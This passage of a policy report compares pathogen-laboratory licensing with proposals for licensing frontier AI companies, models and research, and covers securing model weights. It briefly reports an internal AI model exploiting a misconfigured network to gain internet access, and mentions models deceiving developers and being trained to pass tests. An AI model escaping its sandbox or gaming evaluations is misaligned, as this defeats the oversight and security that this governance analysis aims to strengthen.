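The clearest benefit is that police could now arrest someone like Larry Wayne Harris simply for having plague bacteria. When they found three vials of it in his car in 1995, acquiring them was not itself a crime. He had ordered them on a false letterhead and eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud, as Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*. Morse, a CDC scientist who co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, acknowledges that nobody knows much about the rules' effects.

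Officials have also used their power to close laboratories. From 2003 to 2016 they suspended or revoked 10 institutions' registrations after serious violations. More than 400 institutions were registered at the end of 2012, so the proportion is lower than IAPS suggests. IAPS considers it fairly high, but compares the 10 with the roughly 300 institutions registered in 2016. Still, these cases show that some laboratories broke the rules badly even after passing an inspection and that officials were willing to stop them, though not how many accidents this prevented. A year without suspensions is also hard to interpret, because laboratories may have improved or inspectors may have become more lenient.

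IAPS also credits the programme with preventing about 10 dangerous experiments by late 2021. This estimate is based on data from January 2014 to December 2021, when officials received 113 requests concerning experiments that might need special approval. Only 20 of the experiments needed it, and officials refused eight of those because they could have made a human disease harder to control. This 40% refusal rate shows that officials were not approving everything automatically. But a funder or a university committee might have stopped some of the eight anyway, and nobody knows whether any would have caused harm. The requests came from only nine of 276 registered institutions, and scientists who expected a refusal may never have applied.

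Three former CDC officials told IAPS that the registration process was effective. One said that every maximum-containment laboratory where she had known of serious problems had lost its registration. Another had since taken a senior post at a laboratory that the programme inspects, so she knew the rules from both sides. But this is a small group, and its members are probably sympathetic to the regulator because they used to work for it. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of scientists who work with the agents agreed that the government should regulate the agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system.

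The records on missing samples are encouraging, but a theft could go unrecorded. Laboratories reported 727 losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and no thefts. After investigation, officials confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments, a fungus sample that the FBI concluded a shipping company had destroyed. But a dishonest scientist could take a few cells from a vial and grow more at home, and counting the vials would not reveal the theft.

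Many listed agents, including anthrax, occur in nature, where someone with some training in microbiology could collect them. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, whose work Morse reviews, therefore think the rules improve security most for organisms such as smallpox, which no longer circulates outside laboratories.

### Accident records

If licensing works, accidents should become rarer or less serious, but the historical record is too patchy to check whether they have. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents in which human decisions or mistakes exposed people or animals to highly dangerous pathogens. They range from the 1979 anthrax leak at a Soviet weapons plant, which killed more than 100 people, to infections that laboratory workers didn't notice and blood tests later revealed.

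Manheim and Lewis's list of 71 incidents does not give an accident rate, because they did not search systematically, included weapons tests and bioterrorism, and regard the list as a serious undercount. A review of the medical literature had found only three of the 71. Most of the incidents date from 2002 or later, when American licensing was becoming stricter, but this does not mean the rules caused accidents. Research expanded rapidly after the anthrax letters, and new reporting duties and freedom of information requests revealed incidents that would once have stayed secret.

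Canada has better data, because licensed laboratories have had to report accidents on standard forms since December 2015. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024), by officials at Canada's Public Health Agency, reports that exposures rose from 5.15 per 100 licences in 2016 to 9.44 in 2018, then fell to 3.72 in 2022. An update, *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026), counts 1,058 people affected between 2016 and 2024, of whom 3.4% had a confirmed or suspected infection. Universities accounted for 18% of the people affected but 36% of those infected, though this was only 13 people at universities.

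The fall after 2018 is a good sign but weak evidence for licensing. There are no comparable figures from before the law, the rate doesn't account for how much work each laboratory did, and the pandemic disrupted normal work from 2020. The causes that laboratories reported are more suggestive. Missing, poor or neglected written procedures made up 34% of them in 2016 and 23% in 2022. Balbontin and colleagues think laboratories may have improved their instructions because they had to investigate each accident. But the agency also added examples of human error to its form in March 2018, which probably led laboratories to choose that explanation more often.

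### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

On 5 June 2014, researchers at a CDC laboratory began testing a faster way to detect anthrax. The equipment was in rooms with a lower level of containment, so they had to kill the bacteria before moving them. They treated the bacteria with acid and put some on a plate to check that they were dead. After 24 hours they saw no growth and moved the samples. On 13 June a scientist noticed bacteria growing on the plate.

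CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. Nobody fell ill, and the samples were probably dead, since they had spent 24 hours in acid, while the bacteria on the plate had spent only 10 minutes. Frieden, then CDC's director, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the main cause was the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The researchers had also used an unapproved method and a virulent strain when a safer one would have done. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006, and CDC had corrected that fault but had not dealt with the wider pattern.

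A commercial laboratory in Maryland discovered a larger failure in May 2015, when it found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. Dugway had made 575 such shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004, according to *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The samples travelled by FedEx and other commercial carriers. Nobody fell ill, but 31 workers took antibiotics as a precaution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016).

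Both failures exposed the same gap in the select agent rules. The rules exempt dead organisms, so a laboratory that wrongly believes it has killed a sample can send it to an unregistered laboratory whose staff the FBI has never checked.

Better compliance would probably have prevented the mistake at CDC, but it is less clear that it would have done so at Dugway. The Pentagon's first review found that Dugway staff appeared to have followed their protocols but that the protocols were deficient, according to Inside Defense. They did not ensure a high enough dose of radiation or adequate testing for surviving spores. The Army's later investigation was more critical of the staff and blamed managers for "a culture of complacency". But it could not conclusively link their lapses to the shipments, Federal News Network reports, and it noted that scientists in general did not fully understand how to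 kill anthrax spores reliably.

To discover that a procedure doesn't work, someone has to test the product, as the Maryland laboratory did. An inspector who checks only whether staff follow the procedure will not find the fault. When investigators tested the batches still in Dugway's stores, more than half contained live anthrax, according to a military news report, USFK's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015). Even a few independent tests would probably have uncovered the problem years earlier. Under federal rules, a method for killing a pathogen is now acceptable only if a laboratory has confirmed it with test data. The Pentagon accepted 35 recommendations and had carried out 18 by March 2018, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to measure whether the changes were working.

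In another accident in 2014, a CDC flu laboratory contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, which discovered the mistake in May. The virus never left high containment, because the recipient also had permission to hold select agents. But staff reported the incident late, partly because they did not understand the reporting rules, as CDC later acknowledged.

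### An insider with permission

If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters of 2001, locks and shipping rules would not have stopped him, because he was authorised to work with anthrax and knew how to grow it. But in 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. They were genetically consistent with a flask in Ivins's care, but the committee thought the FBI had not fully explored other explanations. The FBI also relied on circumstantial evidence, such as the hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night, and no court ever tested its case.

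Most of today's rules came after the letters, so the letters are not a fair test of them. But Ivins, who had a clean record, kept working with anthrax for several years after the FBI checks began. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents are a direct response to this weakness. Nobody seems to have measured how well these assessments work.

Manheim and Lewis make a more radical suggestion, to train and employ fewer people to grow pathogens that could serve as weapons. They point out that Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, whereas the only successful attack in their records with an agent this dangerous came from someone with a researcher's training and access. On this view, a large biodefence programme may create more danger than it removes. The argument rests on very few cases, and Manheim and Lewis give little weight to the vaccines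 and treatments that biodefence research can produce. But they identify a real limit of the American system, which checks each person and institution without capping their number.

After 2001 the number of high-containment laboratories in the United States grew quickly. According to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*, 1,495 individual laboratories were registered with CDC by 2010, many of them within the same institutions. More than 13,000 people had approved access in 2012, and that number had fallen by about a third by 2024. A shorter list of agents may explain part of the fall.

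### Divided oversight

GAO has criticised the oversight of American high-containment laboratories since 2007. It reported in 2009 that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many of these laboratories existed or for judging their overall risk. Several agencies each dealt with the laboratories they owned, funded or registered.

In 2017 GAO also pointed to a conflict of interest, because CDC and the Department of Agriculture ran both the select agent programme and some of the laboratories it regulated. To reduce the conflict, each agency can inspect the other's laboratories, and Department of Agriculture staff spent two weeks investigating CDC's anthrax accident. But the agencies run the programme together, so neither is fully independent of the other. GAO also found that the programme had not properly assessed whether its inspections focused on the riskiest work.

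Britain had a similar problem in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright research site in Surrey. Investigators concluded that it had very likely leaked from old pipes carrying laboratory waste to a final disinfection plant. The outbreak led to the slaughter of herds at four locations and stopped British meat exports for months. The laboratories had government licences, but the ministry that issued them was also a major customer for the research. These cases are a stronger argument for an independent regulator than against licensing.

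### The price of a paper

The main study of costs is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010). They counted American research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws, and compared the counts with the research funding awarded. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent. The table uses figures from Morse's account of the study, and the last column is calculated from them.

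| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If costs without the laws would have risen as much as they did for *Klebsiella*, the extra increase was nearly fourfold for anthrax and about one and a half times for Ebola. But *Klebsiella* is an imperfect control, because research on it does not need the same expensive containment and did not receive the surge in funding that followed the anthrax letters. Some of that funding probably went to new projects and to scientists who had yet to produce results. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the rising price of laboratory animals, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to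 grants. The laws probably raised costs, but the table cannot show by how much.

Total output grew because the extra funding more than made up for the loss of efficiency. Dias and colleagues also found that more organisations took part in the research after 2002 and that new authors entered the field. Many of these authors later left, though some may have been students who changed subject after finishing a degree. Collaboration with foreign scientists increased in Ebola research but declined in anthrax research that did not use live, virulent bacteria. The feared mass departure of American scientists did not happen, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), a summary from the researchers' university.

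More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up work on select agents when the rules took effect, and some curators reportedly destroyed their microbe collections instead of registering them. Other researchers never start such work. One former inspector told IAPS about a professor of infectious diseases who avoided select agents because of the regulations, and another interviewee had a colleague who expected to wait a year for permission. Counting publications can't show how many vaccines or treatments such people might have worked on.

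In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers still working with select agents said they had spent research funds on compulsory security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Scientists also complained about paperwork and tedious sample counts. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* attributes part of this burden to stricter rules that some agencies added to those of the federal licence.

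Safety rules do not always hinder research this much. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from chemistry. Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, died in January 2009 of burns from a laboratory fire. The university system then introduced more inspections, more training and stricter procedures for dangerous chemicals. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) followed 592 of the system's chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017. It compared experimental laboratories with those that did only theoretical or computational work, which the new rules barely affected.

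The experimental laboratories published about 3% fewer papers a year relative to the others, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Those that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily cut back on flammable substances and unfamiliar hazardous ones, but did not obviously change what they studied. Besides the rules, criminal charges against the professor in charge of Sangji's laboratory influenced them. The chemists did not have to wait for a government certificate, install security barriers or account for every vial. The study therefore suggests that training, inspections and better procedures can leave research output largely unchanged, but it does not show that licensing would.

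The American government could reduce the cost by regulating fewer organisms. Its list of regulated agents grew from 46 in the 1990s to 79 by 2008, according to *Trimming tiers*. Officials cut it to 66 when they created Tier 1.

### Where licensing works best

Licensing is easiest to enforce when an inspector can identify the dangerous thing and count it. Inspectors can do this fairly well with vials of a named bacterium, but it is harder to tell a dead sample from a live one or to decide when a piece of DNA becomes dangerous. The select agent list covers whole viral genomes but not shorter sequences of concern, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

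Having few sites also helps. Canada has more than four times as many licences as the American programme has registered institutions, and its inspectors can visit most laboratories only rarely. A regulator with thousands of sites would have to either employ many inspectors or base its licences mostly on paperwork.

Inspectors need to understand the science well enough to question a laboratory's methods. At Dugway, someone who knew how hard it is to kill anthrax spores might have asked for better proof that the radiation worked. IAPS judged that most federal inspectors had adequate expertise, but one former official thought they often lacked the practical experience to keep up with new research. GAO has recommended learning from countries such as Britain, where inspectors can draw more on outside experts.

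A regulator depends on laboratories to report what inspectors don't see. Manheim and Lewis explain that many accidents stay hidden because workers expect blame, laboratories fear losing their funding, and governments want to avoid embarrassment. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis while cleaning a chamber for experiments with airborne bacteria. The university did not report the infection to CDC until the following year, after a campaign group asked for its records. CDC then halted all select agent research at the university, which later paid a $1 million fine.

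Punishing concealment makes sense, but people who report honestly must face a much smaller penalty, or they will stay silent and hope not to be caught. In the survey that showed strong support for regulation, many scientists also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Canada's legal protection for people who report accidents addresses this fear. Regulators also must not treat a low number of reports as proof of safety. Frieden told Congress that more reports from CDC's laboratories could be a sign of improvement, because staff might have become more willing to admit mistakes.

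## What should a licence for AI development attach to?

A licensing law has to say what makes a licence compulsory. An American laboratory needs one to possess a listed pathogen, and a British animal researcher needs one for a procedure likely to hurt at least as much as a needle prick. AI has no equally obvious trigger. Lawmakers could require a licence for a model that takes a lot of computing power to train or shows dangerous abilities, for a single training run, for a company that spends heavily on AI, or for a kind of research. Licensing the company looks the most workable, especially if the largest training runs also need approval, but it would not cover small developers.

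### A proposal from 2023

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that requiring a licence to release a model, much as companies need permission to sell a drug, might not be enough. Someone could steal the model before its release, or the company might keep it private and use it to produce inventions to sell. Licensing development would also help officials keep up with the technology.

To obtain this licence, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. Governments rarely require permission so early, but Anderljung and colleagues found two American precedents, the select agent programme and the rule that experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights.

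They did not want to license AI development immediately. They thought a licence was justified only for the most dangerous work, and only if evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker rules seemed inadequate. They worried that licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023. They noted that a government could license either the activity or the company, but did not choose between them. Later proposals differ mainly over which of the two to license.

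### Counting computation

A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶, or 100 trillion trillion, which no model had then reached. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into law, and a draft federal bill uses it too, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The European Union (EU) uses 10²⁵ and presumes that a model above this line poses "systemic risk", but lets the developer argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

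A compute threshold is practical because a company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. Officials also have some chance of detecting an undeclared run, because it uses so many chips that the data centre's owner would probably notice. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes thresholds as imperfect but among the best available ways to pick out models that need a closer look.

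Any fixed threshold soon covers too many models. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's lower threshold is becoming outdated faster. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

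The same threshold can also miss models that matter. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type work through a problem before answering and do better with more time, so part of their ability comes from computing done after training. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it much of the same ability at a fraction of the cost. Raising the threshold would exempt more of these models, while lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

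It is not even clear which operations should count towards a computing threshold. The unclear cases include operations wasted when a run fails halfway and engineers restart it, computing used to generate artificial training data, and learning that continues after a model's release. Legislators can settle these questions by law, but those in different American states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to calculate their totals in whatever way kept them below the threshold.

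Maldonado would rather define frontier models by their dangerous abilities, and wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write and update the definition. This is closer to what people worry about. But Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brought it under regulation. Experts also disagree about how to measure some worrying tendencies, such as a model deceiving its developers, and these are hardest to assess during training, when they are likely to emerge. Test results are therefore more useful for deciding how strictly to supervise a company that already needs a licence than for deciding who needs one.

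### Licensing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build the most advanced AI. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. A law could instead count only spending on computing, or use a hybrid trigger, under which training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation.

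Their main reason is that a rule about the properties of each model would miss dangers that do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a new training method, letting a foreign government steal it and build powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to prevent such things. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, if one is good at acting independently and the other, though much weaker, can supply unpublished facts about biological weapons.

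One argument for licensing AI companies rather than individual models is based on a comparison with banking. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a bank's savings accounts can become unsafe overnight if the bank mismanages its other business, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Companies also modify and combine AI models constantly, which makes it hard to say when a model is new. A regulator of companies can avoid that question by requiring reports at regular intervals and whenever a company makes a decision likely to substantially increase a model's abilities or risks.

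This approach determines who is regulated but not how strictly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options without choosing one. Under the most lenient, companies would only have to disclose their riskiest activities. Under stricter rules, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions. The strictest option would be something like nuclear regulation, with site licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff.

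A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would be particularly obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous abilities spreading to companies far below the threshold. They would still supervise the leading companies, where new dangers are likely to appear first, and invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

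### Approving each model

A company licence does not establish that any particular model is safe. Approval regulation tries to establish safety one product at a time. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, attribute the power of approval regulation to combining compulsory tests with a regulator's veto. A drug company tests more thoroughly than it otherwise would because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject the drug. The company also has a reason to behave well even when its existing drugs are profitable, since it will need approval for the next one.

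*Certified Safe* bases its proposal on aircraft certification. While a model was training, the regulator and the company would together write the requirements for its release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the company would run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for the model's use. Aviation is an attractive example because of its safety record. The paper, published in 2024, reported only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year.

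That count leaves out two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. American officials had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to do the same.

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubts that the drug model suits AI yet. He and Ezell identify several conditions that make it work for medicines:

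- **A clear product.** A drug is a particular molecule, and evidence from thousands of patients applies to the next one who takes it. A customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new software, and the original test results may no longer apply.
- **Familiar dangers.** Doctors know that many drugs can harm the liver, and they know how to measure the damage. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, let alone reliable probabilities. Financial regulators had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis, when they tested institutions against imagined shocks but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices.
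- **Visible testing.** Drug trials involve hospitals, outside scientists and patients. AI companies can test a model in private and may not even write down the results.
- **Few places to hide.** A company can't easily sell an unapproved drug to patients whose insurers pay only for approved ones. An AI developer could move to a country with weaker rules, or use a model internally without telling anyone.

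A drug does little harm if its developer abandons it, but someone can steal and use an AI model even if its developer never releases it. Approval would therefore have to start before training, when there is least to test.

Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests once it has approved a drug and given up its veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI regulator would face this problem constantly, because developers keep changing models after release.

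*Certified Safe* acknowledges many of the same difficulties, including secret internal use and the lack of reliable experiments. Supporters and sceptics therefore disagree less about the obstacles than about how soon anyone can remove them. Carpenter and Ezell note that American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. From 1906 officials could act only against medicines already on sale. In 1938 they gained the power to review a drug's safety before it was sold, and in 1962 the power to demand proof that it worked. AI regulation could also start with reporting duties and add a veto as testing improves. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach is risky if a country cannot easily recover from the first serious failure.

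### Restricting a kind of research

Some campaigners want to pause or ban certain research, whichever company does it. Their main target is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether such a ban would apply to an engineer who uses an AI coding tool to fix a training program, or to one whose tool runs a series of experiments and picks the best result. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, knows of no clear definition that officials could enforce.

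This is a strong objection to a criminal ban. Britain can enforce its 14-day limit on embryo research because days are easy to count. Self-improvement is a matter of degree, and Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that the leading companies are trying to automate large parts of their research. A broad definition could therefore prohibit much of their ordinary work, but they could get around a narrow one by keeping a person nominally in charge of each step.

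Vagueness is a weaker objection to a condition in a licence, because officials can explain the condition through guidance and adjust it as they learn, as biosafety committees do when they judge whether an experiment needs tighter containment. Officials can also regulate a specific event instead of a whole field, for example by requiring a company to evaluate each internal model before using it to help build the next one. Lorica finds this more practical, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough.

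He is less convinced by a proposal that the public should use a model for three to nine months before the company may use it for research. Use by ordinary customers would not reveal what the model might do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. It would also expose the public to a possibly dangerous model before anyone had tried it under supervision.

Security rules for training are easier to write because they don't require a definition of self-improvement. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network and gained limited internet access, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A regulator could require isolated training systems, monitoring for unauthorised activity and reports of serious incidents.

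### One company under each rule

Suppose a company spends $2 billion on developing AI in one year. It runs 400 small experiments of about 5 × 10²³ operations each, and one of them produces a training method that needs a quarter of the usual computation. The company then trains two larger models. The first is a product for sale, trained by the old method with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The second is trained by the new method with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the company keeps it in-house to write code and plan further experiments. A start-up with 20 staff and $5 million downloads another developer's published model and trains it further on virus data, using 10²² operations.

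The table shows which of these would need a licence under each kind of rule.

| A licence is compulsory for | The 400 experiments | The product | The internal model | The start-up's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10²⁶ operations, before release | No | Yes | No | No |
| A model with dangerous abilities | Probably not | If tests reveal them | If the company has to test internal models | If somebody tests it |
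| A training run above 10²⁶ operations, before it starts | No | Yes | No | No |
| A company that spends over $1 billion a year on AI development | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research in which AI helps to build better AI | If AI systems help run them | If AI systems help train it | Yes | No |

Neither rule based on 10²⁶ operations covers the internal model. Yet it is probably almost as capable as the product, since training it by the old method would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and no customer or outside researcher will ever examine it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is low enough to cover it, and Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house might not exempt it.

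Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem of the experiments. Together they use 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the American threshold, but each uses only 1/200 of that threshold. If officials lowered it enough to review every experiment, this company alone would send them 402 applications a year. The officials would probably not recognise the experiment that mattered, because its result would surprise the researchers too.

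The company rule covers everything the large company does. The company would have to protect the new training method from theft, control who used the internal model and report important discoveries, but no official would study each experiment. Officials could review the largest training run separately. Britain combines licences for animal research in a similar way, with one for the establishment and another for each project.

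The start-up escapes every rule in the table unless somebody tests its model. A law could count the computation used to train the model the start-up downloaded, but that might also cover thousands of harmless users of the same model. Rules on outputs suit this case better. A government could restrict access to the most dangerous virus data, or require the original developer to assess what others might do with the weights before it publishes them.

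### Lessons from laboratories

IAPS draws three main lessons for AI from the select agent programme. The first is that a government can license research and development without burdening everyone in the field if it requires licences only for the most dangerous work. The example of the internal model supports licensing development, since a licence that applied only at release would never cover that model.

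IAPS also recommends combining checklists with an assessment of each case. A checklist for AI could include standard questions that test whether a model behaves harmfully. IAPS would keep these tests secret or change them often, because a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. Officials would still have to assess dangers that nobody had thought to list. If they could not tell whether a risk was acceptable, IAPS suggests that development might need to slow or pause.

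Regulators can be uncomfortable making such judgements. One former official told IAPS that leaders at the CDC were wary of risk assessment partly because they might be held responsible if they got it wrong. With a checklist, they could say the laboratory should have followed it. An AI regulator might rely on checklists for the same reason, unless the law protected officials who made reasonable decisions.

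In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggest that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep models secure, and replace many of them with specific rules as knowledge improves. This approach assumes that companies know best how to develop new safety measures but can't be trusted to act in the public interest, and that officials can judge a company's methods before they can write detailed rules. It therefore requires close supervision from the start, because otherwise each company could decide for itself what a principle such as "be secure" means.

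The third lesson is that a government can employ competent inspectors if it trains them continuously and lets them consult outside experts. IAPS expects this to be harder for AI because private salaries are much higher. Inspectors need expertise because the tests themselves may be faulty, just as the Army's method for killing anthrax at Dugway was faulty. An AI inspector who can only read a company's test report will not discover that kind of fault.

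### How far the comparison holds

The select agent programme controls physical things that an inspector can count. An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights. It could also miss a scientist taking a few cells from a vial, but a thief can steal weights from another continent and use them without a laboratory. Inspectors of AI companies would therefore have to concentrate on who had access to the weights and whether the company would notice a large transfer of data.

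Regulators also have no agreed list of dangerous models. Officials can list anthrax because people have studied it for more than a century and it changes little from year to year. A list of AI models would be out of date within months. American officials took nine years to add the SARS virus to their list, and GPT-2 did not exist nine years ago. Whatever the licence was attached to, an AI law would need to let the regulator change the technical criteria quickly.

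AI is easier to license in one respect, because there are fewer organisations to inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, far fewer than the laboratories that American or Canadian inspectors supervise. A regulator could station inspectors permanently at each firm, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. This advantage may not last. Carpenter and Ezell point out that more efficient training methods could allow many small organisations to develop advanced models, and that these organisations would be less able to carry out and report rigorous tests.

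### Small firms and captured regulators

Critics of licensing fear that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. They have some reason to, since the 2023 proposal's many contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety departments, while a small rival might run out of money waiting for a licensing decision. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can increase the power of established firms, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones comply.

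A high spending threshold would protect start-ups more directly, because those below it would need no licence and could tell they were exempt without hiring a lawyer. A compute threshold, by contrast, covers more companies each year as computing becomes cheaper. A spending threshold of $1 billion could still discourage a company spending $900 million from growing, though the government could reduce this effect by introducing the duties in stages.

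The usual alternative, regulating how people use AI, can be harder on ordinary businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected important decisions about people. On their reading, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's software chooses who sees the advertisement.

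Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, is harder to prevent. With so few companies to regulate, officials would meet the same people constantly, depend on them for technical explanations and perhaps hope to work for them later. Anderljung and colleagues proposed waiting periods before officials could take jobs in the industry, regular staff rotation, and advice from independent experts and a wide range of interest groups. Lorica adds a warning about private testing firms. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad securities received top ratings. If a regulator chose the testers and paid them from a levy on the industry, the testers would have less reason to please the company whose model they were testing.

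Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that approval regulation may work best in an industry with only a few large firms. Officials can't watch a thousand companies as closely as they can watch ten. A government that licensed AI development might therefore come to prefer a concentrated industry, even if nobody had lobbied for one. Competition authorities would need the power to challenge licensing decisions that kept new companies out without making anyone safer.

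## How could the people who build AI be regulated?

A licensed AI company would still depend on its engineers, any of whom might copy a model, switch off a safeguard or keep quiet about an accident. American law requires FBI checks of laboratory staff who handle select agents, and exams for people who operate nuclear reactors. It requires neither of AI engineers, so frontier developers mostly write their own rules about what each employee may do.

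| Rule | Position for AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Background checks | Company practice, and part of a European code of practice |
| Continuing reliability checks | Recommended, but not required by law |
| Two-person approval | In use at some companies for access to weights |
| Examination or certificate | Only discussed |
| Named responsible officer | Voluntary at some companies, proposed for law |
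| Duty to report incidents | Law in California and the EU, for companies and not individuals |
| Protection for people who report | Law in California and the EU, with a wider American bill proposed |

### Vetting staff and limiting their access

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model, some of which involve bribing, threatening or planting an employee. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely controlled systems, reduce the number of people who have access to the weights, and set up programmes to detect disloyal or compromised staff. Developers that sign the European Commission's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights.

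A background check before he was hired would probably have cleared Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he copied the contents of hundreds of confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he seemed to be at work. He did all this after Google hired him, so only continuing checks, such as comparing badge records with travel, could have caught it.

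American companies also have less information about applicants than the government does. They can buy a commercial background check with the applicant's consent, but they generally cannot search FBI or intelligence files, and they cannot get an employee a security clearance unless a government agency sponsors it. Officials would therefore have to do the vetting under the NSA's idea of requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography research.

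Two-person approval means nobody can take a dangerous action alone. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to model weights. It also limited how fast data could leave its systems. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and a thief can send only 10 megabits a second, the theft takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. OpenAI described a similar approval system for weights in 2024. But Anthropic did not promise that its security standard would stop sophisticated insiders who already had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights.

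These measures protect large files much better than they protect ideas. An engineer can remember a training method that saves three-quarters of the computation and explain it to a new employer. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor.

### Examinations and named officers

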